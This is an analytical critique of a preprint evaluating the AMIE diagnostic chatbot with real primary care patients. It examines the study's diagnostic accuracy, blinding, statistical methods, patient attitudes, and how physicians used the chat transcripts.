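Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful chats probably reflect premature closure, a physician's habit of settling on an explanation too early and not looking for others. That may be true of some chats, but a flat line could equally mean that the answer was not available by text. If a diagnosis depends on looking at a rash or culturing a urine sample, more questions may not help. To tell these two explanations apart, someone would have to read the 43 transcripts and check whether AMIE failed to ask about something the patient could have told it.

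Using Gemini as the judge adds some uncertainty, because AMIE also ran on Gemini and the judge might count AMIE's wording as a match more readily than a physician would. However, matching an entry to a known diagnosis is easier than diagnosing, and any leniency would apply to both groups. The two physicians had already scored the final lists by hand, but the preprint doesn't report whether Gemini's scores at the last turn agreed with theirs.

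The finding about confidence holds up better, because the team did not use confidence to sort the conversations. But with 55 chats in one group and 43 in the other, the analysis could have missed a modest link between confidence and accuracy. It also pools chats run on Gemini 2.5 Pro with chats run on Flash, which could hide a link within each model if one habitually writes 80% where the other writes 60%. Still, a PCP has no good reason to trust an AMIE list more because AMIE gave its first entry a high probability.

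### Whether doctors should see the reasoning

Brodeur and colleagues infer from this analysis that just giving physicians the model's reasoning is "unlikely to improve their diagnostic performance". They cite studies in which physicians' confidence was also unrelated to their accuracy.

If AMIE's probabilities are just as high when it is wrong as when it is right, they won't help a PCP tell good lists from bad ones, and they might give a bad list false authority. AMIE's reasoning also includes the facts it relied on and the possibilities it dismissed, but the team did not analyse whether those were sound or whether a physician could have spotted the mistakes.

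In Ruth's case, AMIE might write that a fracture is unlikely because she has no pain at night. Her PCP could check the transcript and see that AMIE never asked about night pain. The PCP could catch this error from AMIE's explanation, but not from the 85% beside plantar fasciitis alone. A person can recognise this kind of error without knowing the right diagnosis, as the supervisor did when AMIE placed a past surgery in the future.

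The team's conclusion may still be correct for more practical reasons. The reasoning was too long to read before an appointment, and in 16 of the 60 surveys the PCP had not got to the transcript or summary. A tired PCP could also come to believe a wrong diagnosis after reading a long, fluent argument for it. But no PCP in the study saw the reasoning, so its effect on them is untested. A short version, perhaps two lines per diagnosis with the evidence for and against, would be easy to try. Some PCPs could get AMIE's list with those lines and others the list alone, and the researchers could compare the two groups' diagnoses for patients who later had a test.

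## Comparing AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the PCPs'

Brodeur and colleagues conclude from the clinical evaluators' ratings that AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to the PCPs'. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a fairly large advantage for either AMIE or the PCPs.

### How the team hid the source

All eight evaluators are co-authors of the preprint, and most work at the hospital that the practice belongs to. Some had also been AI supervisors, though nobody rated a case they had supervised. The evaluators had a stake in the study and were colleagues of the PCPs, so it was important that they not know whose work they were rating.

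The PCPs had only written ordinary notes in the patients' records, so the three internists who settled the final diagnoses also extracted the PCPs' diagnoses and plans from those notes.

The team then made AMIE's and the PCPs' diagnoses and plans look alike. For each patient, they cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one, which usually meant cutting AMIE's. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote every plan as two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps of 10 to 20 words each. The team instructed Gemini to make each plan sound as if the chatbot had written it, to avoid the past tense, and not to add or remove anything.

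Three evaluators rated each case, with the two versions labelled A and B in random order. They first scored each version separately from 1 to 5, with one score for the diagnoses and one each for the plan's appropriateness, cost-effectiveness, practicality and safety. Then they compared A and B side by side.

The team used the median (middle) of the three ratings, so one unusually harsh or generous evaluator could not decide a result. But this also means that a plan counts as fine if one evaluator considered it dangerous and the other two considered it fine. In the side-by-side comparison, a median of "equal" could mean that all three evaluators saw no difference, or that one preferred AMIE, one preferred the PCP and one saw no difference.

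### What cutting and rewriting may erase

If the PCP of Ruth, the invented patient with the sore heel, wrote only "plantar fasciitis" in her record, the team would cut AMIE's list to its first entry, which is also plantar fasciitis. The evaluators would then see two identical lists, without the stress fracture that AMIE had listed second.

This cut could hurt AMIE, because the final diagnosis was often further down its list. If every PCP had recorded just one diagnosis, the cut would have removed a correct entry for 33 patients. But it also spares AMIE any penalty for listing unlikely conditions that a PCP would have to consider. The evaluators compared only the top of each list that AMIE gave to patients.

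The template for plans causes a different problem, because it makes sparse and busy plans look more alike than they were. Ruth's PCP may have ordered no tests, but Gemini still had to write exactly two diagnostic steps without adding anything, which it could do only with filler, such as saying that she needs no imaging for now. For a patient with back pain, AMIE might have proposed blood tests, an X-ray, an MRI scan and a referral, and Gemini would have had to fit them all into the same few lines.

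A plan's cost depends largely on how many tests it includes, so the rewriting probably narrowed the gap in cost-effectiveness. The PCPs' plans were still more cost-effective, which makes that finding more convincing.

Two other instructions in Gemini's prompt could have affected the PCPs' plans more than AMIE's. A note often records what the PCP has already done, such as a throat swab that came back negative, and Gemini had to turn this into a recommendation or drop it. Gemini also had to assume that the patient would see their PCP in person within a week, and not mention that visit. This suits AMIE's plans, because AMIE wrote them before the appointment, but Gemini might have dropped a PCP's instruction to come back on Friday.

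The team checked 30 of AMIE's rewritten outputs and 30 of the PCPs' by hand. The raters flagged one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes in AMIE's outputs, and nothing in the PCPs'. Two of the flags may have been on the same output, so the rewriting altered two or three of AMIE's 30. At that rate, seven to ten of AMIE's 98 outputs would have reached the evaluators with a different clinical meaning, unless the team corrected them. The preprint does not report whether the alterations made AMIE look better or worse.

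The audit flagged none of the PCPs' 30 outputs, but their true rate of problems could still be as high as about 10%. The preprint's main text mentions an audit of 270 outputs without explaining how that number relates to the 60 in the appendix. It also says that the audit "ensured semantic integrity", which is too strong for a check that found three problems.

### The ratings

The side-by-side comparisons came out as follows for the 98 patients:

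| | PCP much better | PCP slightly better | Equal | AMIE slightly better | AMIE much better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses | 9 | 9 | 67 | 11 | 2 |
| Plans | 5 | 21 | 47 | 20 | 5 |

The PCP had the better diagnoses for 18 patients and AMIE for 13. The PCP had the better plan for 26 patients and AMIE for 25. Of the 11 strong preferences about diagnoses, nine favoured the PCP. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a difference, but it would be worth knowing whether an examination or an old record gave the PCP the advantage in those nine cases.

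The separate scores show more of a pattern. The p-values come from a paired test and include a correction for testing five ratings.

| Rating | PCPs: top mark | AMIE: top mark | PCPs: 3 or lower | AMIE: 3 or lower | Corrected p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses | 66 | 59 | 8 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of plan | 74 | 64 | 6 | 17 | 0.1 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 86 | 66 | 3 | 15 | 0.004 |
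| Practicality | 91 | 73 | 0 | 6 | 0.003 |
| Safety | 87 | 86 | 5 | 7 | 1.0 |

The PCPs got more top marks than AMIE on all five ratings, though only one more on safety. Yesil's summary of the Lancet version also reports that physicians did better on cost-effectiveness and practicality, but "consistently" is the wrong word, because both plans got the top mark for practicality for at least 66 of the 98 patients. AMIE's plans were usually practical, and the gap came from a minority of weaker ones.

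Oddly, the PCPs led on cost-effectiveness and practicality but only tied on overall plan quality. The counts alone don't show why. The evaluators may have given those two qualities little weight, or they may have liked something about AMIE's plans that the four separate ratings didn't cover, such as thoroughness.

The p-value of 1.0 for safety also doesn't rule out a difference in the worst plans, which matter more for safety than the typical ones. Two of AMIE's plans got a median score of 2 on a scale where 1 means likely to cause avoidable harm, so at least two of the three evaluators scored each of them 2 or lower. None of the PCPs' plans had a median that low. Two plans out of 98 hardly affect a test based on all the scores. Nobody acted on AMIE's stored plans, so these two put no one at risk.

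### How the paired test works

Brodeur and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two scores for each patient. Pairing the scores this way is better than comparing the averages of two unrelated groups, because some complaints are easy to plan for and anyone would score well on them.

Here are invented practicality scores for six patients:

| Patient | PCP's plan | AMIE's plan | Difference | Rank |
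| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Dropped |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Dropped |

The test drops the ties and ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring the sign. The three differences of one point would take ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets the average, 2. The two-point difference gets rank 4. The ranks in the PCPs' favour add up to 8, and those in AMIE's favour to 2.

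If PCPs and AMIE wrote equally practical plans, each difference would be equally likely to favour either. With these four differences, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 half the time, so the p-value is 0.5. For the real practicality scores, the corrected p-value was 0.003, so chance is a poor explanation.

Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance, so the team used the Bonferroni correction, multiplying each p-value by five, up to a maximum of 1. Dividing the corrected p-value for appropriateness by five gives an uncorrected value of about 0.02, which is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

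A strict correction prevents false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss, so it suits a claim of difference better than a claim of similarity. The PCPs had ten more top marks for appropriateness, and AMIE had almost three times as many plans scoring 3 or lower. AMIE's plans were probably somewhat less appropriate too, even though the preprint reports no significant difference.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

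A high p-value can mean that the difference is small or that the study had too few patients to detect it, so it doesn't show that two groups are equal. A study of ten patients, for example, would rarely find a significant difference between a good physician and a mediocre chatbot.

A confidence interval is more useful here because it shows the range of differences consistent with the data. For diagnoses, the PCPs led 18 to 13, or by about 5 percentage points. The standard error of this paired difference is √(18 + 13 − 5²/98) / 98, or about 5.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from a 6-point lead for AMIE to a 16-point lead for the PCPs.

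The interval for plans is wider because the evaluators more often preferred one side over the other. The PCPs led by one point, and the interval runs from a 13-point lead for AMIE to a 15-point lead for the PCPs.

To show that two things are equivalent, researchers choose a margin before they see the data, which is the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. The whole confidence interval for the difference has to fit inside that margin. Equivalence tests usually use a slightly narrower 90% interval, which for diagnoses runs from a 4-point lead for AMIE to a 14-point lead for the PCPs. If the team had chosen a margin of 10 points in either direction, the study would have failed to show equivalence for either diagnoses or plans.

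A test of whether AMIE was not much worse than the PCPs could ignore the end of the interval that favours AMIE. Both comparisons would still have failed with a 10-point margin, but would have passed with a 20-point margin. Few clinics would ignore a difference that large, though, and nobody should pick a margin after seeing the results.

The preprint sets no equivalence margin, which is understandable because the comparison was a secondary aim of a feasibility study. A study would need roughly 270 patients to have an 80% chance of showing that the diagnoses were equivalent within 10 points, and roughly 450 for the plans. These estimates assume that there is no real difference between AMIE and the PCPs, and that evaluators rate them equal as often as they did in Boston.

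Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the ratings "suggested" similar quality, which is fair, but they overstate the result in the discussion by using "demonstrated" instead. Yesil is right that the study does not establish clinical equivalence.

### Whether the evaluators could tell

The team asked the evaluators to guess which version came from AMIE. The evaluators guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. Brodeur and colleagues describe this as "only 59%" and suggest that their blinding methods could be a model for future trials.

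The evaluators guessed the source in about 82 of the 98 cases and were right in 58, so about 70% of their guesses were correct. The 59% figure looks closer to chance because it counts every case without a guess as wrong. Random guessing would get 70% right less than once in a thousand attempts. If the evaluators had no real clue in the 24 cases they got wrong, they probably got about 24 others right by chance. That leaves about 34 cases, or a third of all the patients, in which they recognised the source.

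The three evaluators for each patient also graded that patient's conversation with AMIE, in which AMIE presented its list of diagnoses towards the end. An evaluator who remembered the list could have recognised it whatever its length or style. The preprint doesn't discuss this. The plans were harder to recognise this way, since the chat contained at most some suggested next steps.

The correct guesses don't prove that the ratings were biased. An evaluator may have found one plan more practical and then guessed that a physician wrote it, in which case the guess didn't affect the rating. A simple check would be to compare the ratings in the 58 cases that had a correct guess with those in the other 40. If the PCPs' advantage in practicality appeared only in the 58, bias would be a more serious worry, though an obvious difference in quality could produce the same pattern.

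Future trials could still copy the equal-length lists and the random order. They should have one group of people grade the conversations and another grade the plans, and they should allow "no tests" as an entry in a plan.

### What AMIE and the PCPs each knew

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the PCPs, who had the examination, the record and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. They still describe their aim as a "fair" comparison, meaning that each side worked in its natural way. AMIE had done better than the PCPs in the earlier tests with actors, but the physicians in those tests were mostly limited to text chat.

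Whether the comparison was fair depends on its purpose. A clinic that wants to know whether a chat could replace a visit should not adjust for AMIE's inability to examine patients, because that limitation is part of the answer. To test whether AMIE reasons as well as a physician, a researcher would need to give both the same facts, for example by giving a physician only the transcript and asking for a list of possible diagnoses and a plan.

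The Boston results don't quite answer the clinic's question either, because the PCPs had looked at AMIE's material before at least 44 of the 98 visits. This may have improved their diagnoses, in which case AMIE would have compared better against PCPs working alone. It may also have led some PCPs to repeat AMIE's mistakes. Either effect would make the two lists more alike, which may help explain why the evaluators rated 67 pairs of lists as equal.

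The PCPs had some disadvantages too. They wrote their notes to document a visit, and a busy physician may consider three diagnoses but record only one. AMIE produced its list and plan partly for other people to evaluate. The diagnosis scale partly offsets this disadvantage, since its top mark requires a list that includes "the correct diagnosis". If the evaluators treated the final diagnosis as the correct one, the PCPs would almost certainly have included it for the 35 patients whose final diagnosis was based only on the PCP's own opinion.

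### Why AMIE's plans were costlier

Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's plans scored lower on cost-effectiveness and practicality because it had less information than the PCPs. Without an examination or a medical record, AMIE was right to keep more diagnoses open, which requires more tests. Ruth's PCP can skip the X-ray if squeezing her heel doesn't hurt, but AMIE can't do that check, so it has more reason to ask for an X-ray.

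This explanation is plausible, but a competing one is that language models tend to recommend too much regardless of what information they have. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* describes a November 2026 study that supports this second explanation. The researchers gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits, asked for a plan for each, and priced every test and referral at Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians'. The systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medicines.

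In two-thirds of those visits the physician had ordered no tests, but every AI system recommended some. Systems built for medicine did not recommend fewer tests than general chatbots. When the researchers told the systems to be cost-conscious, the systems recommended fewer tests, but still more than the physicians had ordered.

The effect of that instruction is the most useful result for interpreting AMIE's scores. The systems had the same facts about each patient with or without the instruction, so at least part of the extra cost came from a tendency to over-order rather than from missing information. It is unclear how much of the rest missing information caused, because Stanford Health Policy does not specify whether the systems saw the physicians' examination findings. AMIE was not reported to be among the systems tested and might have behaved differently.

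The Boston evaluators also used no prices. They judged whether a plan used too many resources "at this point in the patient's care", so their scores can't show how much more AMIE's plans would have cost. AMIE may have looked worse because it wrote its plans before anyone had examined the patient, when a longer list of tests is easier to justify. For practicality, the evaluators judged whether staff could easily carry out a plan in "our health system". The PCPs worked in that system and knew which scans were easy to book, while nothing in the preprint suggests that AMIE had this information.

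The team could test these explanations on the same 98 patients without running another clinic study. AMIE could write each plan from the chat alone, then with the patient's earlier record added, and then with the PCP's examination findings as well. If missing information is the cause, the plans should become cheaper at each step. To see how much a better prompt could improve the plans, the team could have AMIE write another set from the chat alone, with instructions to avoid unnecessary tests and a list of what the clinic can easily provide. Physicians could also write plans from the transcripts alone. If their plans cost as much as AMIE's, the missing examination and record would be the more likely cause, but if they were much cheaper, AMIE's developers would have to change how it decides what to order.

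## Asking patients what they thought

Patients generally liked talking to AMIE, but fewer than half were confident that it would keep their information confidential. The team gave patients three online surveys and interviewed 20 of them.

| Survey | Completed, of 98 patients | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the chat | 90 | Background, use of technology, attitudes towards AI |
| After the chat and debrief | 89 | Attitudes towards AI, quality of the conversation |
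| After the visit | 88 | Attitudes towards AI, usefulness of the chat, how the visit went |

Response rates were about 90%, so the missing surveys probably made little difference. The counts also leave out people whose sessions failed, which is a bigger gap because those people may well have had the worst experience of AMIE.

### The attitude scale

The General Attitudes towards AI Scale measures how people feel about AI overall. Patients rated their agreement with the nine statements in the team's version on a five-point scale. Six were favourable, such as "I am impressed by what artificial intelligence can do" and "Using artificial intelligence is pleasant". The other three expressed concerns, such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous".

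Each patient's score was the average of their nine answers. A higher average means a more favourable attitude only if the three concerns are scored in reverse, so that strongly disagreeing that AI is dangerous gets 5 points.

According to the preprint, scores rose after the chat, both overall and separately for usefulness and concerns (p < 0.001 for each). Scores after the visit did not differ clearly from those after the chat (p = 0.86 overall). The team first used a Friedman test, which ranks each patient's three scores and checks whether any survey tends to rank higher than the others. They then compared the surveys in pairs with the Wilcoxon test. Hits Radio reports that the Lancet version also found an improvement in attitudes.

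Brodeur and colleagues call the rise "persistent", but the visit took place no more than five days after the chat. The goodwill lasted through the appointment, but the study does not show whether it would last a month or withstand a bad experience with another chatbot.

The preprint's text doesn't give the size of the rise, and the p-value is a poor guide to it, because even a tiny rise can produce a low p-value. Suppose Ruth, the invented patient with the sore heel, agrees before the chat that AI makes many errors, is neutral afterwards, and keeps her other eight answers the same. Her score rises by a ninth of a point. If 12 of the 80 patients changed as Ruth did and the rest didn't change, the Wilcoxon test would give a p-value of about 0.0005, but the average score would rise by less than 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

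The real change was probably larger, because people's answers vary a little from one survey to the next and the rise had to stand out from that variation. The change in concerns may have been modest. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam write in a description of the graph that concerns "remained near neutral", so patients' worries had apparently eased but not gone away.

The analysis also used only patients who had completed all three surveys. There must have been between 71 and 88 of them, depending on how many patients missed more than one survey.

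### What else could have raised the scores

In the survey after the chat, the researchers reminded patients that they had seen the statements before and asked them to respond again "after your experience". That wording made it fairly obvious that the researchers were looking for a change, and some patients may have reported one to please them, especially after a physician had just spent time answering their questions.

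The debrief is another possible cause, which Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, mentioned in comments published by Hits Radio about the Lancet article. If AMIE had confused or frightened a patient, the debrief could have resolved the problem before the patient answered the survey about the chat. The team could have avoided this by surveying patients before the debrief, except where a safety problem couldn't wait.

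Relying on paid volunteers is less clearly a problem for this result than for the satisfaction ratings. People who are open to AI will tend to score high in every survey, which raises their scores overall but not necessarily the change between surveys. Sceptics may even have had more room to improve, but they might also have disliked the chat and become more negative, and there is no way to tell from this study which would have happened.

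The study had no comparison group that filled out an ordinary form and had the same talk with a physician, so it's unclear how much of the rise was due to the chat. There are also no ratings of conversations with human interviewers at the same clinic to compare with AMIE's.

### Ratings of the conversation

The team asked patients about the conversation itself with questions reused from the studies with actors. Most came from the General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire, which British patients use to rate their doctors. Patients rated AMIE from "poor" to "very good" on politeness, listening, putting them at ease, assessing their condition, explaining it, involving them in decisions and arranging treatment. They also answered four questions on confidentiality, honesty, confidence in AMIE's care and whether they would be happy to use it again.

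Four more questions came from PACES, a British exam for physicians. They covered how well AMIE dealt with the patient's concerns, checked their understanding, showed empathy and looked after their welfare. Another question was about how well it built a relationship with the patient.

Brodeur and colleagues report that patients rated AMIE particularly well for politeness, listening, putting them at ease and explaining. Most would also be happy to use it again. Fewer than 10% of patients gave an unfavourable rating on any question from the General Medical Council questionnaire.

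Patients gave AMIE lower ratings for involving them in treatment decisions and providing a suitable treatment plan. The team had told AMIE to leave both to the PCP, and more than 20% of patients marked these questions as impossible to rate or not applicable. The questionnaire was designed for a doctor who handles the whole consultation, so these lower scores aren't much of a criticism of AMIE.

After the visit, patients answered some of the most useful questions: whether they had felt comfortable typing their symptoms to an AI, whether the PCP seemed well informed, and whether they had avoided repeating themselves. The preprint's text does not report their answers. The number of patients who had to repeat themselves would be a better measure of the chat's value than AMIE's politeness.

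### Liking AI and trusting AMIE

In its March post, Google describes the rise on the attitude scale as an increase in "trust in AI", and Brodeur and colleagues also use the word "trust" for it in their discussion. But none of the scale's nine statements mentions trust or AMIE, and only three refer to hospitals, healthcare or being a patient. Ruth could be more impressed by AI afterwards and still not want AMIE to have her medical history.

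The patients' other answers suggest that many felt this way. Fewer than half agreed that AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half agreed that it was honest and trustworthy. These were the only two questions on the General Medical Council questionnaire without a favourable majority among the patients who gave a rating.

Few patients actively distrusted AMIE, though. Fewer than half agreed and fewer than 10% disagreed, so more than 40% must have been neutral or declined to rate it. Neutral is a sensible answer on confidentiality, because a patient can tell from a chat whether the chatbot is polite, but not where the transcript is stored or who can open it.

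Patients may have found the question about confidentiality harder to answer because both the supervisor and the PCP could read the chat. Hospital staff later removed identifying details by hand, and a member of the team checked the transcripts again before they went to Google for analysis. These precautions were reasonable, but a patient who knew about them all might still hesitate to call the conversation confidential.

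The question on honesty is harder to interpret because it combines two qualities. A patient might believe that AMIE wasn't trying to deceive them but still not trust it to be right. The question is also a strange one to ask about software, and some patients may have chosen "neutral" for that reason.

Low trust could still make the interviews worse if it leads patients to leave things out, but the team did not compare patients' trust with how much they disclosed. They cite research suggesting that trust in medical AI comes partly from patients' relationships with their clinicians. All the Boston patients already belonged to the practice, so patients might have less trust in a chatbot offered by an unfamiliar company.

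### How physicians rated the same conversations

The clinical evaluators graded the transcripts too, and their median ratings were close to perfect on nearly everything. These are some of them:

| What AMIE did | Top mark | Second-highest | Middle or lower | Not rated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked about the main complaint | 97 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asked about past illnesses | 83 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
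| Asked about medicines | 81 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Asked about family history | 43 | 5 | 7 | 43 |
| Explained information accurately | 93 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Addressed the patient's concerns | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Showed empathy | 92 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Built a relationship | 85 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The few low ratings were mostly for coverage of the patient's background. Evaluators did not rate family history in 43 conversations where, according to Brodeur and colleagues, they considered it acceptable to leave out. That is fair for a complaint like Ruth's heel. Gaps in past illnesses and medicines also matter less in a practice where the PCP can look up the missing information than in a clinic that has never seen the patient.

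Scores this high can't distinguish a good interview from an excellent one. They also seem to be an unreliable way to find mistakes. Every conversation got one of the top two marks for accuracy, although a supervisor had corrected AMIE for describing a past surgery as if it were still to come.

Brodeur and colleagues call the evaluators in this part of the study "blinded", which is misleading. The evaluators were asked how well "the AI" had done in the conversation, and they had no human interviews to grade, so they knew they were grading AMIE.

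### Why the patients were less impressed

Physicians gave higher ratings than patients on all four of the PACES questions that both groups answered. Brodeur and colleagues point to a review that found little correlation between physicians' and patients' ratings of the same consultations. But a low correlation doesn't explain the gap, because the two groups could disagree about which conversations were better and still give the same average score.

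Part of the gap may come from how the ratings were combined. If each evaluator gave the top mark 80% of the time, independently of the others, the median of three would be the top mark about 90% of the time. One evaluator's lower rating usually left the median unchanged, whereas each patient's rating counted by itself, so any lower rating reduced the patients' score.

The two groups also judged different things. Evaluators read finished transcripts, where they could see that AMIE had acknowledged a worry and asked a sensible question about it. Patients had to log in, share a screen and, in some chats, wait for slow replies. An evaluator can give full marks to a sympathetic sentence that did little for the patient. The team suggests that evaluators may also have compared AMIE with the rushed histories they see at work. Patients may have compared it with a doctor they know.

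Hits Radio reported that one patient became anxious after AMIE listed cancer as a possible diagnosis. A doctor later rated the conversation "somewhat harmful". The list may have been medically sound, and someone reading only the transcript could miss the patient's anxiety. In their interviews, some supervisors also worried that AMIE could feed health anxiety by taking every fear seriously. Patients rated how well AMIE put them at ease, but they were not asked whether the chat left them more worried.

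### Why the actors were more impressed

Actors in the earlier studies rated AMIE higher than the Boston patients did, even though the first of those studies used a much older model. Brodeur and colleagues suggest the difference may reflect fundamental limits of simulated consultations.

The difference in trust fits that explanation best. The team notes that real patients and actors gave similar patterns of ratings, with the main exception of trust, which real patients consistently rated lower. An actor playing Ruth shares an invented medical history, so a leak wouldn't harm the actor, but the real Ruth has to consider who might see her list of medicines.

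Other differences between the studies could also have contributed. Unlike the Boston patients, the actors did not know which chats were with the AI, and AMIE may have benefited from being compared with PCPs who were new to text chat. AMIE was also allowed to give a full management plan in the studies with actors, so its conversations would have felt more complete.

The evaluators' ratings, unlike the patients', were higher than in the first study with actors. Brodeur and colleagues take this as a sign that results from simulations carry over to real patients. The ratings support that claim for how physicians judge AMIE's transcripts, but simulations appear to overestimate how favorably patients feel about the chat.

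### The 20 interviews

The team interviewed patients to help explain the survey answers. During recruitment, it offered them an extra payment to talk about the chatbot afterwards. At first the interviews took place after the visit, but so many people dropped out that the team began holding them straight after the chat. Patients interviewed before the visit could describe what they expected from it, but not what happened there. The preprint does not give the number of patients interviewed at each stage.

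Of the 20 patients interviewed, 16 were women. Eleven were White, three were Black or African American and two were Asian. Black patients made up 15% of the interviewees but 26% of the study. Their underrepresentation is unfortunate because Brodeur and colleagues cite interviews about another health system's chatbot in which some people, particularly those from groups with historical reasons to distrust healthcare, reported more trust because they did not feel judged. Three Black interviewees are too few to tell whether AMIE had a similar effect.

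A member of the study team ran each interview, and the researchers grouped the notes into themes. This method works well for learning what people care about, but not for measuring how common each opinion is. The preprint's summary uses words like "many" and "frequently", without counts.

Many participants were sceptical at first but warmed to AMIE during the conversation. They described it as empathetic and human-like, and said that its detailed questions and plain language made them feel understood. Some found it easier to approach than a clinician because they felt none of the intimidation or pressure of a medical appointment. A chatbot might keep this advantage even over a very good doctor, although a physician was listening to every one of these chats.

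In the interviews, patients worried mainly about privacy and whether AMIE could handle complex or high-risk problems. They wanted clearer information about how their data would reach the PCP and what safeguards would apply outside a study. Privacy was also a concern in the survey, which makes that worry more credible than one raised only in the interviews.

Participants also said they would use such a chatbot for ordinary primary care questions, which is how the clinic used AMIE, but not for emergencies.

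## Giving the transcript to the PCP

Patients wanted to know how their answers would reach the PCP. In Boston, research staff emailed the answers, but the PCP did not get a chance to read them before at least 16 of the 98 visits.

### How the transcript reached the PCP

AMIE ran as a separate web application that was not connected to the clinic's electronic health record. After each chat, staff had to store the transcript and summary securely on the clinic's systems and then email them to the PCP. Brodeur and colleagues say these steps needed lead time. The protocol allowed chats from five days before the visit up to the day itself, so staff may sometimes have had only hours to complete them.

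The 16 cases in which PCPs had not reviewed the material come from the survey they filled in after each visit. The team asked these PCPs why, but the preprint doesn't report their answers. Some emails may have arrived too late, and some PCPs may have been too busy to open them. A clinic would need to know the reasons, because sending the emails sooner would not help a PCP who has no time to read them.

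For the 26 patients booked with residents, the team sent the transcript only to the resident, because it couldn't predict which of the practice's attendings the resident might discuss the patient with. The attending still had to oversee the final plan, but may have known only what the resident passed on, and could not easily have told whether a detail came from the patient, the resident or AMIE.

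### Helpful in 33 of 44 readings

| | Visits | Share of 98 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient finished the chat and saw the PCP | 98 | 100% |
| PCP returned the survey | 60 | 61% |
| PCP had reviewed the material | 44 | 45% |
| PCP found it helpful for preparing | 33 | 34% |
| PCP found it very helpful | 18 | 18% |

Hits Radio reports that AMIE helped doctors prepare in 75% of cases, which is 33 of the 44 visits in the third row. Those 33 visits are 34% of all 98.

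The 34% is a minimum, since some of the 38 PCPs who returned no survey may also have found the material helpful. If all of them did, the share would be 72% (71 of 98). The true share is probably well below that, because a PCP who never opened the email had little reason to fill in a survey about it.

The 75% figure is also imprecise. With 44 independent answers, the 95% interval would run from about 61% to 85%. But the answers weren't independent, because one PCP could fill in surveys for several patients. Eleven attendings had 62 of the 100 bookings, so a few of them may have supplied many of the 44 surveys. The preprint doesn't report how many different PCPs answered.

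The form may also have encouraged favourable answers. After the rating, it asked why the material was helpful or unhelpful and gave three sample reasons, all positive. One was that AMIE had uncovered information the PCP would not otherwise have had. It would be useful to know how often that happened, but the preprint reports none of the written answers.

### Harm, trust and changed behaviour

These are the answers from the 44 surveys in which the PCP had reviewed the material:

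| The PCP's view | Firm yes | Milder yes | Neutral | No | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing with AMIE was helpful | 18 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Preparing with AMIE was harmless | 25 | 5 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| I trust the information | 10 | 18 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| The chat may have changed what I did | 9 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

Only one answer reported harm ("somewhat harmful"), probably for the patient whom AMIE's mention of cancer had made anxious. The 13 neutral answers are harder to interpret, because the middle option, "neither harmful nor harmless", is nearly a contradiction. Those PCPs may have been unsure or thought the question didn't apply.

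In 28 of the 44 cases (64%), PCPs trusted the information in the transcript, and in one they distrusted it. They were asked only one question about trust, so their answers don't distinguish trust in the patient's account from trust in AMIE's list of diagnoses, both of which are in the transcript. A PCP could reasonably trust the account more than the diagnoses.

In 25 of the 44 cases (57%), the PCP thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did at the visit. Brodeur and colleagues don't say whether the changes were improvements, and a PCP would answer "definitely yes" for a good change or a bad one. For example, the PCP of Ruth, the invented patient with the sore heel, might read that she has started jogging and squeeze her heel bone to check for a fracture. That is a good change if the PCP would otherwise have skipped the test. But if the PCP orders an X-ray only because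 AMIE listed a fracture, Ruth may pay for a scan she didn't need. The PCP might also skip the usual questions because the summary seems complete.

The team asked PCPs why their behaviour had or hadn't changed. Comparing those 25 explanations with the patients' records would give at least a rough count of good and bad changes.

### What ten PCPs said in interviews

The team interviewed the ten PCPs who had the most patients in the study. This was a sensible way to learn about workflow, since a PCP who has read only one transcript can't say much about using them routinely. But most of the ten were probably attendings, given how the bookings were distributed, so the interviews may contain little from residents, who were the majority of clinicians who agreed to take part.

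The PCPs mainly described a shift from gathering facts to verifying them. Ruth's PCP could say, "I see this started three weeks ago, after you took up jogging," and let her correct any mistakes, instead of asking her when the pain began. The PCPs said this left more time for counselling and for planning treatment with the patient.

Checking a summary with the patient is a good way to find wrong facts, but it often won't reveal missing ones. If AMIE never asked Ruth about steroid tablets, which can weaken bones, she could confirm every line of the summary and the PCP still wouldn't know that she takes them. A PCP who relies on the summary therefore has to look for questions AMIE didn't ask.

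PCPs compared the transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. In the United States, the third year is usually the first that students spend mainly with patients. PCPs also said the summaries often had more detail than standard intake notes. The student comparison is modest praise, because students tend to be thorough without yet knowing which details matter, and a supervising doctor normally checks the important parts again. The AI supervisors rated AMIE higher, as a "resident-level tool", but they were describing the whole conversation and added that it worked best under clear supervision.

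The PCPs also said that, in their experience, patients who had looked up their symptoms online brought scattered information that didn't fit their own case, while those who had talked to AMIE arrived with a coherent story and prepared questions, and seemed less anxious. The team didn't measure anxiety, and the patients had also talked to a physician in the debrief, which could have calmed them and helped them organise their thoughts.

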